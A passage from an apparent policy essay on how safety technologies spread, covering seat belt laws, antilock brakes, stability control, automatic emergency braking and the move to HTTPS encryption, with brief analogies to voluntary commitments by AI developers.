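State governments moved sooner, starting with Wisconsin, which passed the first law requiring belts in new cars, effective with the 1962 models. Time's *The Belts Have Fastened*, an article from the early 1960s, counted six states and the District of Columbia with such laws and 30 more states with bills pending. By then every carmaker sold belts as an option, and the industry expected them to be standard by 1965. With so many states about to act, carmakers had a good reason to fit belts in cars sold in every state before the law required it.

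In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which set up a federal agency to write safety standards for new cars. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) explains that Congress acted largely because carmakers seemed to pay too little attention to safety. The agency's first group of standards covered seat belts, and from 1 January 1968 all new cars had to have them.

This got belts fitted but had little effect on whether people wore them. In the mid-1960s, Time's *Why Cars Must—and Can—Be Made Safer* reported that 30% of American cars had belts and that 36% of drivers who had them always used them. Together, these figures suggest that about 11% of drivers always wore a belt. By 1983, when most cars on the road had belts, observers found only 14% of people in front seats wearing them, according to Kidd. The 11% and 14% figures are not strictly comparable, since the first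 appears to be based on drivers' own reports rather than observation. But belt use had barely risen while the share of cars with belts had roughly tripled. Many of the first belt owners had chosen to pay for belts, so they were probably keener to use them than people who later got belts whether they wanted them or not.

The low rate of use also undermines Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths by delaying the adoption of belts for ten years. The estimate is based on Ford's forecast that belts would save 20,000 lives a year, which assumed that everyone would have belts and wear them. If only 14% of people had worn them, belts would have saved closer to 28,000 lives over the ten years, even if every car had had them from the start.

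In 1973 federal regulators required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the driver had buckled up. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who says that Congress received more letters of complaint about this than about Nixon's "Saturday Night Massacre" during Watergate. In 1974 Congress abolished the requirement and limited seat belt warning buzzers to eight seconds.

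### Laws that made people wear them

The Australian state of Victoria began requiring people to wear seat belts in 1970. New York passed the first such American law for adults in 1984, and AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline* counts 29 states that adopted one between 1984 and 1987.

Carmakers were among the strongest supporters of belt-use laws. The federal government had told them to install automatic protection, such as airbags, unless enough states passed adequate belt-use laws by April 1989. Airbags were expensive, while a belt-use law cost a carmaker almost nothing. Roos describes executives from GM and Chrysler lobbying state legislators in person. Too few states passed laws that qualified, so the industry ended up with both belt-use laws and the requirement to install automatic protection. Albaum adds that driver airbags then had strong sales appeal in the early 1990s. Unlike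 belts, they worked without any action by the driver. Albaum had been a director of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags and supported the book, and he does not claim to be neutral.

New York's seat belt law set a fine of up to $50. Roos reports that, according to state officials, belt use reached 70% in less than a year. Independent observers recorded belt use in New York, New Jersey, Illinois and Texas before and after the states' laws took effect. They found a large rise in the first month and then a partial decline.

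Before-and-after counts cannot separate the effect of a seat belt law from that of other changes, such as publicity or a general trend toward wearing belts. Winnicki (1995) tried to separate them in *Safety Belt Use Laws*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), using records of people killed in crashes in every state from 1983 to 1994. States passed their laws at different times, so Winnicki could compare each state before and after its law, and with states that had not yet passed one, while allowing for income, unemployment, vehicle age, alcohol and other influences.

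Belts save lives, so belt wearers are underrepresented among the dead, and the method has to correct for this. If 20% of the people killed were wearing belts, and belts prevent 45% of deaths, then about 31% of the people in potentially fatal crashes were wearing them.

Winnicki also separated the effect of a law from the effect of how police could enforce it. Under "primary" enforcement, police may stop a car just because someone in it is unbelted, while under "secondary" enforcement they may issue a ticket for this only after stopping the car for another reason. Winnicki estimates that passing a law raised belt use among the fatally injured by at least 25%, and that primary enforcement added at least another 15%. These are presumably percentage points, because a 25% increase on a base of 14% would be far too small to produce the drop in deaths that Winnicki derives from it. A law reduced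 deaths by an estimated 12.6%, and primary enforcement by a further 5.9%. Higher fines were also associated with more belt use.

The estimates of lives saved, unlike those of belt use, assume that people drive the same way with a belt on. The economist Sam Peltzman questioned that assumption in 1975. States that chose primary enforcement may have differed from the others in ways that Winnicki could not measure, and only nine of the 49 jurisdictions with belt laws had primary enforcement at the start of 1995.

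North Carolina's "Click It or Ticket" campaign, which began in 1993 and combined publicity with police checks, is more direct evidence about enforcement because the state already had a belt law. Kidd reports that belt use among drivers rose from 64% to 80% after the first three weeks of enforcement. Kidd also cites more recent studies finding that switching from secondary to primary enforcement now prevents fewer deaths than earlier research suggested, which makes sense if the drivers easiest to persuade already wear belts.

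Discomfort is still the most common reason people give for never wearing a seat belt, along with the belief that it is unnecessary and a dislike of being told what to do. Part-time users often say that they forget or are not going far. Longer reminders help those who forget. In one experiment with part-time users, a chime that lasted at least 100 seconds increased belt use by about a third. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began rating carmakers' reminders in 2022, and the share of tested models with a good rating rose from 17% in the first year to more than 60% of 2024 models. Carmakers made these improvements under private pressure, before a stricter federal standard that takes effect in September 2028.

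In 2025, 91.3% of adults in front seats wore belts, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). The rate was 91.9% in states with primary enforcement and 88.7% in the rest. That gap of about 3 percentage points was down from 11 a decade earlier. New Hampshire is the only state that has never required adults to wear belts. Roos put belt use there at about 70% in 2020, five times the national rate of 1983 but about 20 points below the rest of the country.

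## Antilock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking

Antilock brakes (ABS) sold well even though no law required them. In the United States, they appeared on a few luxury cars in 1985 and on more than half of new cars by 1994. Buyers paid for them before anyone knew whether they prevented crashes on real roads. When researchers had enough crash records to check, they found that ABS had almost no effect on the number of fatal crashes. Electronic stability control, which uses the same hardware, worked much better and became compulsory. Automatic emergency braking then spread under a voluntary pledge, and carmakers are still resisting a federal rule that requires more.

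### How antilock brakes spread

In an emergency, many drivers brake so hard that the wheels lock. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver turns the steering wheel, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. An antilock system measures each wheel's speed. When a wheel is about to lock, the system releases that wheel's brake, lets it roll and applies the brake again, many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal.

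Antilock brakes (ABS) did very well on test tracks. *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994), a study for NHTSA, describes panic stops that the agency ran between 1988 and 1991. No vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line stops with ABS on, but vehicles did so in 72 of 88 stops on one very slippery surface with ABS off. ABS shortened stopping distances by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete but by only 5% on dry concrete. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, because locked wheels plough into loose stones, which helps stop the car.

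At first only expensive cars had ABS. Then, in the 1991 and 1992 model years, General Motors, which had resisted seat belts in the 1950s, made ABS standard on high-volume family cars such as the Chevrolet Caprice and Cavalier. In December 1991 Congress told NHTSA to consider requiring ABS, but the 1992 models were already on sale, so the prospect of a mandate probably doesn't explain GM's decision.

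By 1994 GM had made ABS standard on virtually all its cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study*. The brakes added up to $500 to the price of a car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety accused carmakers of running misleading commercials about stopping power and of marketing ABS as an alternative to airbags. A Ford spokeswoman replied that customers were voting for ABS with their dollars. That was only partly true of GM's customers, because some models, such as the 1992 Cavalier, came with ABS as standard.

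Some insurers also gave discounts for cars with ABS. The track tests gave them reason to expect fewer claims, but they did not yet have loss records like those the mill insurers had used.

### What the crash records showed

The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of the Insurance Institute, published the first large comparison in January 1994. It compared collision claims for models that gained standard ABS in 1992 with claims for the same models from 1991. Claims per insured car and the average payment were about the same for both years, so insurers had no savings to fund a discount. A GM spokesman called the data "cursory". Kahane raised the better objection that many claims come from low-speed bumps, where ABS makes no difference, and that opposite effects in different kinds of crash can cancel out in the total.

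Kahane's own study, published that December, found opposite effects of this kind. It compared the first two model years of various cars with ABS to the last two without it. Because nobody knew exactly how far each group of cars had travelled, Kahane used fatal crashes between vehicles on dry roads, which ABS hardly affects, as a comparison. The cars without ABS had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes (rollovers or collisions with fixed objects) and 1,021 comparison crashes, a ratio of 0.422. The cars with ABS had 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.540. Relative to the comparison crashes, fatal run-off-road crashes were therefore 28% more common in the cars with ABS.

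Estimated by the same method, fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, and fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 27%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Even the gains came with a small harm to others. On wet roads, a car with ABS was more likely to be hit from behind, because the driver following it often couldn't stop as quickly.

*Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems* (Farmer, Lund and colleagues, 1997) addressed another possible objection, that cars with ABS might differ from older ones in other ways. It included only models with no other significant design changes, and compared model years no more than two years apart. The overall rate of fatal crashes was again about the same with and without ABS. But vehicles with ABS were more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants, and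 less likely to be in crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles.

This is the reverse of the usual externality. Customers paid for ABS to protect themselves, and in fatal crashes the benefit went to strangers.

In July 1996 NHTSA indefinitely postponed any ABS requirement for cars and light trucks (which include pickups, SUVs and vans). Farmer (2001), in *New evidence concerning fatal crashes*, repeated the comparison with crashes from 1996 to 1998. Vehicles with ABS were still less likely to be in crashes that killed people in other vehicles, but they were no longer more likely to be in crashes that killed their own occupants.

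Many safety researchers concluded that the problem had been temporary. Kahane and Dang (2009) doubted this in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, because the newer studies used only two or three years of data and could easily have missed a smaller increase. Those studies also didn't account for airbags, which many models gained at about the same time as ABS. Airbags can turn a fatal crash into a nonfatal one, so a comparison that leaves them out will attribute their benefit to ABS.

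Kahane and Dang used records from 1995 to 2007 and corrected for airbags. They estimated that ABS reduced fatal crash involvements by 1% for cars and increased them by 1% for light trucks, but neither effect was statistically significant. Among cars with ABS, fatal run-off-road crashes were still 9% more common (34% on wet, snowy or icy roads), while fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals were 13% less common.

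The results were better for crashes of all severities, which ABS reduced by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks. It reduced crashes with injuries by about as much. On slippery roads, cars with ABS had 37% fewer at-fault collisions with other vehicles, an improvement the track tests had led people to expect. The Highway Loss Data Institute may have missed the overall reduction because it had claims from only one model year and could not separate out low-speed collisions.

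### Why more cars ran off the road

One possible reason is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety device makes them feel protected. The best-known case for it is Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), which compared American road deaths after the safety laws of the 1960s with the number predicted from earlier trends and found no clear reduction. Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars drove less carefully, so fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did.

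A 1980s experiment with taxis in Munich seemed to confirm that ABS had this effect. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a taxi company that had ABS in only some of its otherwise identical cars. Over three years, the taxis with ABS crashed about as often as those without. Observers who posed as passengers, without knowing which taxis had ABS, recorded sharper cornering and more near misses in the ones that did. The company later made its drivers pay part of the repair bills and threatened to dismiss those with bad records, and crashes fell across the fleet.

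Taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and learn exactly what the brakes can do, but many private motorists knew almost nothing about theirs. In an NHTSA telephone survey described in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001), 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had ABS. Those drivers are unlikely to have driven faster because of it. A Canadian closed-course experiment, which Mazzae and colleagues also describe, is consistent with this. Drivers who had practised emergency stops with ABS drove faster than those with ordinary brakes, but drivers who had only heard its benefits explained did not drive significantly faster.

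Mazzae and colleagues placed laser speed guns and video cameras on bridges over four divided highways in Ohio. They filmed nearly 10,000 licence plates and used vehicle records to find out which cars had ABS. Cars with and without ABS did not differ significantly in speed, and the researchers concluded that risk compensation was not occurring in everyday driving.

That claim is stronger than their data support. Drivers with ABS were slightly faster on average at all four sites, and even a very small difference could matter. Suppose that ABS reduces the risk of a fatal crash by 10% at any given speed, and that the risk rises with the fourth power of speed, a common rule of thumb. A driver would then lose the whole benefit by going 2.7% faster, which is less than 2 miles per hour at a speed of 65. The team also had to avoid two-lane country roads for the safety of its staff, so the study provides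 little evidence about speeds on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

The pattern of crashes is a stronger argument against risk compensation. Peltzman's account implies that drivers who go faster or follow more closely should hit more pedestrians and cars. With ABS, fatal collisions with pedestrians fell, and so did collisions with other vehicles. Some drivers may well have become less careful, but that can't be the main reason only run-off-road crashes increased.

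Misuse of the brakes explains the timing better. Drivers of older cars had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which defeats the purpose of ABS. The system also makes a noise and shakes the pedal when it works, and some drivers took this for a fault and lifted their foot. In 1995 NHTSA, carmakers and insurers began a campaign to teach people to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was 28% in the years before the campaign and averaged 9% in the years after it began. Kahane and Dang also cite a study by Harless and Hoffer, which found the early increase almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. Those drivers may have been slowest to learn how the brakes worked.

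Misuse is a weaker explanation for the 9% increase that remained. That increase was about the same in older and newer cars, and it was largest for cars that hit a fixed object sideways. Those fatal crashes rose by 30% overall and by 85% on slippery roads. A car that hits a tree sideways has usually been sliding, and Kahane and Dang suggest that steering while braking may have started the slide.

A tyre has limited grip, shared between braking and turning. In a simplified model, the squares of the shares used for each cannot add up to more than 1. If braking takes 95% of the available grip, turning can use only √(1 − 0.95²), or about 31%, and a wet road reduces the total grip. When a driver brakes hard and swerves, a car without ABS keeps sliding straight ahead, perhaps into the car in front, while a car with ABS turns and may then skid off the road.

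NHTSA tested drivers' reactions by moving a Styrofoam car into their path on a test track. Some steered too sharply, but few of them left the road. On dry pavement, 69% of drivers did not brake hard enough to activate the ABS or lock the wheels. Steering is the explanation that best fits the crash pattern, but nobody has demonstrated it, and Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the increase.

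### What buyers got for their money

Kahane and Dang roughly estimated that ABS added $382 to the price of a vehicle in 2006, or $6.5 billion a year across 17 million new vehicles. They valued the damage, minor injuries and other losses it prevented at $6.0 billion to $7.6 billion, or $353 to $447 per vehicle. The estimate leaves out the cost of extra fuel and repairs, as well as any benefit from preventing serious injuries.

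Buyers therefore got roughly their money's worth from ABS, but probably not the benefit they expected. NHTSA warned in 1994 that many drivers believed the main purpose of ABS was to reduce stopping distances, which it called a serious misconception. Some of the benefit went to insurers and other road users rather than the buyer. On the other hand, a driver may reasonably value being able to steer while braking, even if that benefit doesn't show up in the fatality statistics.

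Demand for ABS was also limited. ABS was usually optional on small economy cars, and few buyers chose it. Between 1999 and 2003, manufacturers stopped including ABS as standard on several models, and its market share fell. In the 2005 model year, about 40% of new cars still lacked it.

Motorcycles show the opposite mismatch between demand and safety value. A motorcycle usually falls over if its front wheel locks, so riders have good reason to brake too gently, and ABS lets them brake hard. In 2022 Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that fatal crash rates were 22% lower for motorcycles with ABS than for the same models without it. Riders who pay extra for ABS may already be more careful, which would exaggerate the effect, but only a large difference in care could explain all of it. The European Union began requiring ABS on new motorcycles above 125 cc in 2016. The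 United States still has no such requirement, so American riders can buy new motorcycles without ABS, even though motorcycles are where ABS appears to save the most lives.

Heavy trucks are the only class of American vehicle for which regulators have required ABS in its own right. New truck tractors have had to have it since March 1997, and NHTSA's *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (2010) estimates that ABS reduces crashes by about 3%.

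### Stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) counters skids that ABS can't prevent. Its sensors measure the speed of each wheel, the angle of the steering wheel, the car's sideways acceleration and how fast the car is rotating. A computer uses these measurements to work out where the driver is trying to go and compares that with where the car is going. If the car begins to slide, the system brakes one or more wheels individually, or reduces engine power, to bring it back into line. ESC needs the wheel sensors and brake valves of ABS, but unlike ABS it works even when the driver isn't braking.

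Kahane and Dang report estimates of how antilock brakes (ABS) and stability control affect fatal crashes. The figures for stability control come from a 2007 NHTSA study that compared vehicles with both systems to vehicles of the same models with only ABS.

| Change in fatal crashes | ABS alone | Adding ESC to ABS | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, all fatal crashes | −1% | −14% | −15% |
| Cars, running off the road | +9% | −36% | −30% |
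| Light trucks, all fatal crashes | +1% | −28% | −27% |
| Light trucks, running off the road | +6% | −70% | −68% |

ABS increases the number of fatal run-off-road crashes by 9%, and stability control then reduces that higher number by 36%, for a combined reduction of about 30%. These are early estimates based on crashes up to 2004, when most cars with stability control were expensive. But even half the estimated effect of stability control would far exceed anything ABS achieved alone.

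Stability control also differed in that good evidence of its effectiveness came before most new vehicles had it. Mercedes-Benz first offered it in 1997, and researchers had good evidence that it worked by 2004, when no more than 17% of new cars or light trucks had it. Congress asked for a rule in 2005. NHTSA issued one in April 2007, which phased in from September 2008 and required full compliance by September 2011.

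According to NHTSA, 53% of new light trucks and 22% of new cars had stability control in the 2007 model year. The shares rose to 69% and 25% in 2008, and to 85% and 47% in 2009, when the mandate began to apply.

Stability control offered the greatest benefit in light trucks, which tend to roll over when they skid, and carmakers adopted it fastest there without being forced to. But some of that growth came after Congress had acted, and carmakers may have been preparing for the rule, as they had with seat belts. Adoption in cars grew slowly until the rule took effect, and then the share of cars with stability control almost doubled in a single year.

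Assuming that adoption would otherwise have stopped at its 2008 level gives a rough upper limit on what the mandate added. Stability control reduces a car's fatal crashes by 14%, so compared with no stability control at all, fatal crashes would be 3.5% lower with the system in 25% of cars and 14% lower with it in every car. Going from 25% to 100% therefore removes about 11% of the fatal crashes that would have remained. The result for light trucks is also about 11%, because far fewer of them lacked the system but the reduction for each was twice as large.

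The stability control rule's real contribution was smaller if adoption would have kept rising without it. The history of ABS suggests that adoption would have stopped well short of 100%, because ABS had been on sale for twenty years and was still missing from about 40% of new cars. Those were mostly cheaper models, whose makers would have had to add both ABS and stability control. The rule obliged them to, so by September 2011 every new car had ABS, fifteen years after NHTSA shelved the idea of requiring it.

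### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect a vehicle or person ahead. It warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety persuaded 20 carmakers to promise to put it in at least 95% of their new vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds when fully loaded, and 2026 for heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds.

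IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 companies kept the promise. All of them met the first target, and Stellantis, the last to finish, met the second by putting the system in every heavier vehicle it made in the year to August 2026. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had already met the second target, and the other 15 companies sell no vehicles of that weight in the United States. The commitment included a number, a deadline and a test. Voluntary commitments, which AI developers have also made, are easier to check when they include all three.

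The test was easy to pass, though. A system had to cut the vehicle's speed by at least 10 miles per hour in one of two trials, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 miles per hour in both. A car could therefore pass even if it struck the test target at 15 miles per hour in the faster trial. The pledge did not require systems to detect pedestrians. It also let a company omit automatic emergency braking from most of its heavy pickups, as long as it met the 95% target across all its vehicles.

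Many current systems do much better than this, and the Institute gives part of the credit to its own published ratings. It began testing whether cars brake for pedestrians in 2019 and later added tests at night. In 2024 it replaced its original test with one at higher speeds that includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. The Institute has an interest in crediting its own ratings, and there is no comparison group of carmakers that stayed outside both the pledge and the ratings. Still, carmakers can earn a better rating by exceeding the pledge's minimum, and the pledge itself offered no reward for doing so.

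The federal rule demands more than either. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, trace it to the infrastructure law of 2021, which ordered NHTSA to set minimum standards for this kind of technology. The rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024 requires new vehicles to:

- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at any speed up to 62 miles per hour;
- detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark;
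- begin braking automatically at speeds up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian.

As with trains, the energy that brakes must absorb rises with the square of the speed, so the two standards differ by more than their speeds suggest. Stopping from 62 miles per hour removes nearly ten times as much energy as slowing from 25 to 15 (62² = 3,844, compared with 25² − 15² = 400). The system also has to detect the obstacle from much further away. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, beyond what existing systems already achieved.

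Carmakers that had kept the pledge fought the rule through their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which asked NHTSA to reconsider it. In November 2024 NHTSA corrected one of the pedestrian tests and clarified the requirements for warning signals, but otherwise left the rule largely unchanged (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The group's president called this decision "disastrous" and predicted more expensive cars and frustrated drivers. In January 2025 the group asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court paused the case the following month so that the new administration could decide what to do.

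On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move large carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that the technology has advanced less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for evidence on how often the systems brake when nothing is in the way, which could itself cause a crash. Despite the announcement's title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final decision.

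Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and the industry had more than five years to prepare. But NHTSA's preliminary results suggest that many cars could not pass the new tests. The dispute is now about how well the systems work rather than whether cars have them. Pedestrians often have the most to gain from better performance at night, but they have no part in choosing the car.

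## Encrypted web connections

Visitors to a website have no say in whether it encrypts its pages. For the web's first twenty years, most sites did not. In 2015, more than half of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser were still sent over the internet in readable form. By about 2020, nearly all were encrypted, although no general law required private sites to do it.

### How HTTPS works

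When someone opens a web page, the browser and the site's server exchange messages through other people's equipment, such as a café's wifi router and the machines of several network companies. HTTP, the web's original protocol, sends these messages as plain text. Anyone who controls a machine along the way, or listens in on an open wifi network, can read or change them.

HTTPS sends the same messages through an encryption protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security), whose early versions were known as SSL. In simplified form, a connection works like this:

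1. The server sends the browser a certificate, a small file that contains the site's domain name and a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority has signed it.
2. The browser checks that it trusts this authority, that the domain name matches the address the visitor asked for, and that the certificate has not expired.
3. The server proves that it holds the private key that belongs to the public key in the certificate. An impostor could copy the certificate but not the private key.
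4. The browser and server agree on a new secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other. If anyone alters a message on the way, the receiving side detects it.

The visitor therefore knows that the page came from the site named in the address bar, and that nobody read or changed it in transit. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) describes the limits of this protection. An eavesdropper can often still see the site's name and how much data passes. HTTPS also doesn't protect visitors from a site that is itself malicious, and a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a domain they own.

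Browser and operating system makers decide which certificate authorities to trust. If they drop an authority, websites have no reason to buy its certificates, because visitors would see a warning instead of the page. This power later gave browser makers a lot of influence over how the web handled encryption.

### Why most sites did without it

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, introduced HTTPS so people could send credit card numbers safely. *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018) quotes a 1995 article that listed Netscape's basic server software at $1,495 and the version that could take card payments securely at $5,000.

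Shops and banks had good reasons to pay for encryption. Customers were nervous about typing card numbers into a web page, so encryption brought in sales. American law also limits a cardholder's loss from fraud to $50, which leaves most of the loss with banks and merchants. In the adoption rule, both b (the firm's gain in savings and sales) and s (its share of the harm) were high.

For a news site or a discussion forum, both were close to zero. If someone on the same network stole a member's password, the theft harmed the member but hardly affected the forum. Few visitors chose a forum by how it handled passwords. One advice page from 2005 told readers to expect no encryption on most message boards and not to reuse their banking password there.

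In the mid-2000s, even three of the five largest American banks put login forms on unencrypted home pages. The form encrypted the password when the customer submitted it, but an attacker could alter the page beforehand to send the password elsewhere. Bank of America said it had left its home page unencrypted to make it load as fast as possible.

Large sites typically objected that encryption would slow them down and require more computing power. Setting up an encrypted connection takes much more calculation than sending a page. Around 2010, one processor core could set up at most about 2,000 encrypted connections a second but could answer more than 10,000 unencrypted requests. Gmail offered users permanent encryption in July 2008 but left it off by default because it could slow down their mail.

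Network engineers disagreed that month about whether companies could afford encryption. On a mailing list for network operators, Matthew Petach predicted that Gmail would find it painful once it had as many users as Yahoo, because the cost of encryption often outgrew the revenue it brought in. Giagnocavo (2008) replied that some processors could already encrypt traffic with almost no penalty.

Gmail made HTTPS the default in January 2010, and Google reported that year that encryption took less than 1% of the processing load on Gmail's front-end machines. The most demanding calculation happens at the start of a connection, and a person reading mail then sends many requests over that same connection. Google had expert engineers and controlled its own software, so not every site could necessarily match this figure, but the result showed that the computing itself was no longer a serious obstacle.

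### The price of a certificate

Small sites had a different problem, the price of a certificate. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a one-year certificate for a single domain from the five largest commercial authorities cost $178 on average in 2015. Prices ran from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated the basic certificates identically. One authority had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged to cancel them. That became a problem in 2014, when Heartbleed, a serious software flaw, forced many sites to replace their certificates.

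Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, and they had to repeat the job every year or so. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly set up, and that about 13% were set up so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Owners let about a fifth of trusted certificates lapse, which made browsers show alarming messages that could easily drive visitors away.

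Suppose a forum has 5,000 members, and encryption would save each of them an average of 10 cents a year in expected harm, or $500 in total. The certificate costs $178, and the owner's time costs another $50. The members would gain more than twice what encryption costs, but the owner would pay the full $228 and get almost nothing back.

Older devices were another obstacle. At first, a server generally needed a separate internet address for each encrypted site it hosted. A 2003 extension to the protocol removed this need, but only for visitors whose software supported it. *History of HTTPS Usage* reports that versions of Android too old to support it still had a 41% share in July 2013. By July 2015 the share was 6%, and hosting companies could put many encrypted sites on one address without losing many visitors.

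### Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues certificates automatically and for free. It began as two projects, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The projects merged in 2013, and the service opened to the public in December 2015.

The basic type of certificate confirms only that the applicant controls the domain, which a computer can check. The site's server runs a program that requests a certificate for, say, example.org. Let's Encrypt replies with a value that the program must put in a file at a particular address on the site. To check that the applicant controls the site, Let's Encrypt then tries to fetch the file, and it issues the certificate if the contents are right. The program can install the certificate and later renew it in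 the same way. Applicants can instead put the value in the domain's entry in the internet's address directory, but 86% of successful checks in mid-2019 used the web server.

The check isn't perfect, because an attacker who can divert internet traffic may be able to intercept the request for the file. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that another of Let's Encrypt's methods was unsafe on many shared servers, where one customer could pass the check for another customer's domain. Let's Encrypt switched that method off at once and later replaced it.

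Let's Encrypt certificates last only 90 days, which pushes site owners to automate renewal rather than do it by hand four times a year. Automation also keeps Let's Encrypt cheap to run. It had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019, and the nonprofit behind it, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), had 13 full-time staff that May.

Donations and corporate sponsors pay for this. ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says that tens of thousands of people have donated since 2015 and Let's Encrypt now serves 762 million websites. The forum owner in the example above no longer has to pay $178 or spend an hour on installation. The owner still ignores most of the harm to members, but the cost is so low that even a slight benefit is enough to justify encrypting the site.

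Many website owners didn't have to do anything to get encryption. About 200 hosting companies, which run websites for other people, built Let's Encrypt into their services. EFF (2016) reported that companies including Squarespace, Shopify and WordPress.com had made HTTPS the default for the sites they hosted, so one company's decision could encrypt hundreds of thousands of sites or more. The hosting company mostly has to complete a single engineering project, and it can advertise the result to customers.

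In 2019, the five largest commercial certificate authorities still charged at least as much as they had in 2015. For some of the certificates they sold, they also checked the owner's legal identity. Browsers used to give some of these certificates a special display, which should have helped honest businesses stand out, much as brand names do in Akerlof's used-car market. But research found that visitors did not notice or understand the difference, and browser makers began removing the special display.

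### Firesheep and Snowden

While certificates were still expensive, two events made large companies take encryption more seriously. The first was the release of Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on, in October 2010. After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a "cookie" that works as a temporary pass, and the browser sends it with every request. Many sites encrypted the password but not the cookie. Firesheep collected the cookies of other people on the same wifi network and let its user enter their Facebook or Twitter accounts with a click.

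Experts already knew about this old weakness, but now anyone in a coffee shop could exploit it. Facebook offered an HTTPS setting in January 2011 and Twitter followed in March. Both left it off at first, so it protected only people who knew to look for it. Facebook warned that encrypted pages would load more slowly and that some features would not work.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was monitoring. Facebook made HTTPS the default for all users in July. Wikipedia, which the leaked documents named as a target, did so for logged-in users in August, and Yahoo Mail followed in January 2014. Facebook had said in 2011 that it hoped to take this step, so the disclosures probably affected its timing more than its decision to switch.

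*History of HTTPS Usage* argues that the larger effect was on what technical people thought encryption was for. Most had considered it necessary for payments and logins but not for news or reference pages, and afterwards many wanted to encrypt everything. That opinion didn't lower anyone's costs, and most page loads in Chrome were still unencrypted two years later, but it was popular among the engineers who build browsers.

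### Pressure from browsers and search engines

Browser makers are gatekeepers because a website can reach its visitors only through a browser. Encryption protects browser users, so browser makers had a reason to care about a harm that site owners could ignore. Google probably had a commercial reason too, since it earns its money from advertising and some internet providers were inserting their own adverts into unencrypted pages. Insurers and large customers could play a similar role for AI developers, though none of them controls access to nearly all of a developer's users.

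Google and the other browser makers applied pressure in several ways:

- **Search ranking.** In 2014 Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results. It described this as "a very lightweight signal", but many sites depend on search traffic and work hard for small gains in rank.
- **Faster protocols.** HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, came out in 2015, and the main browsers supported it only over encrypted connections. Its successor, HTTP/3, has TLS built in. Encryption had once been the slower choice, and now a site needed it to get the fastest connections.
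- **New features.** Browsers made some functions available only to HTTPS pages, including access to the camera and microphone and the tools that let a page work offline.
- **Warnings.** In January 2017 Chrome began to label HTTP pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages.

These private requirements differ greatly in strength. A video-calling site cannot work without a camera, so it had to encrypt. A site that only publishes recipes could stay unencrypted and accept a small grey label, which visitors often overlooked.

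Governments that required HTTPS mostly did so only for their own websites. In June 2015 the White House budget office told federal agencies to move all their public sites to HTTPS by the end of 2016, and EFF reported significant progress by that deadline. The Netherlands legally required government bodies to use HTTPS, years after they were supposed to have adopted it voluntarily. Neither rule applied to private companies. The rules may have helped HTTPS spread by setting an example and creating business for suppliers, but government sites receive only a small part of the web's traffic.

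### Which changes mattered most

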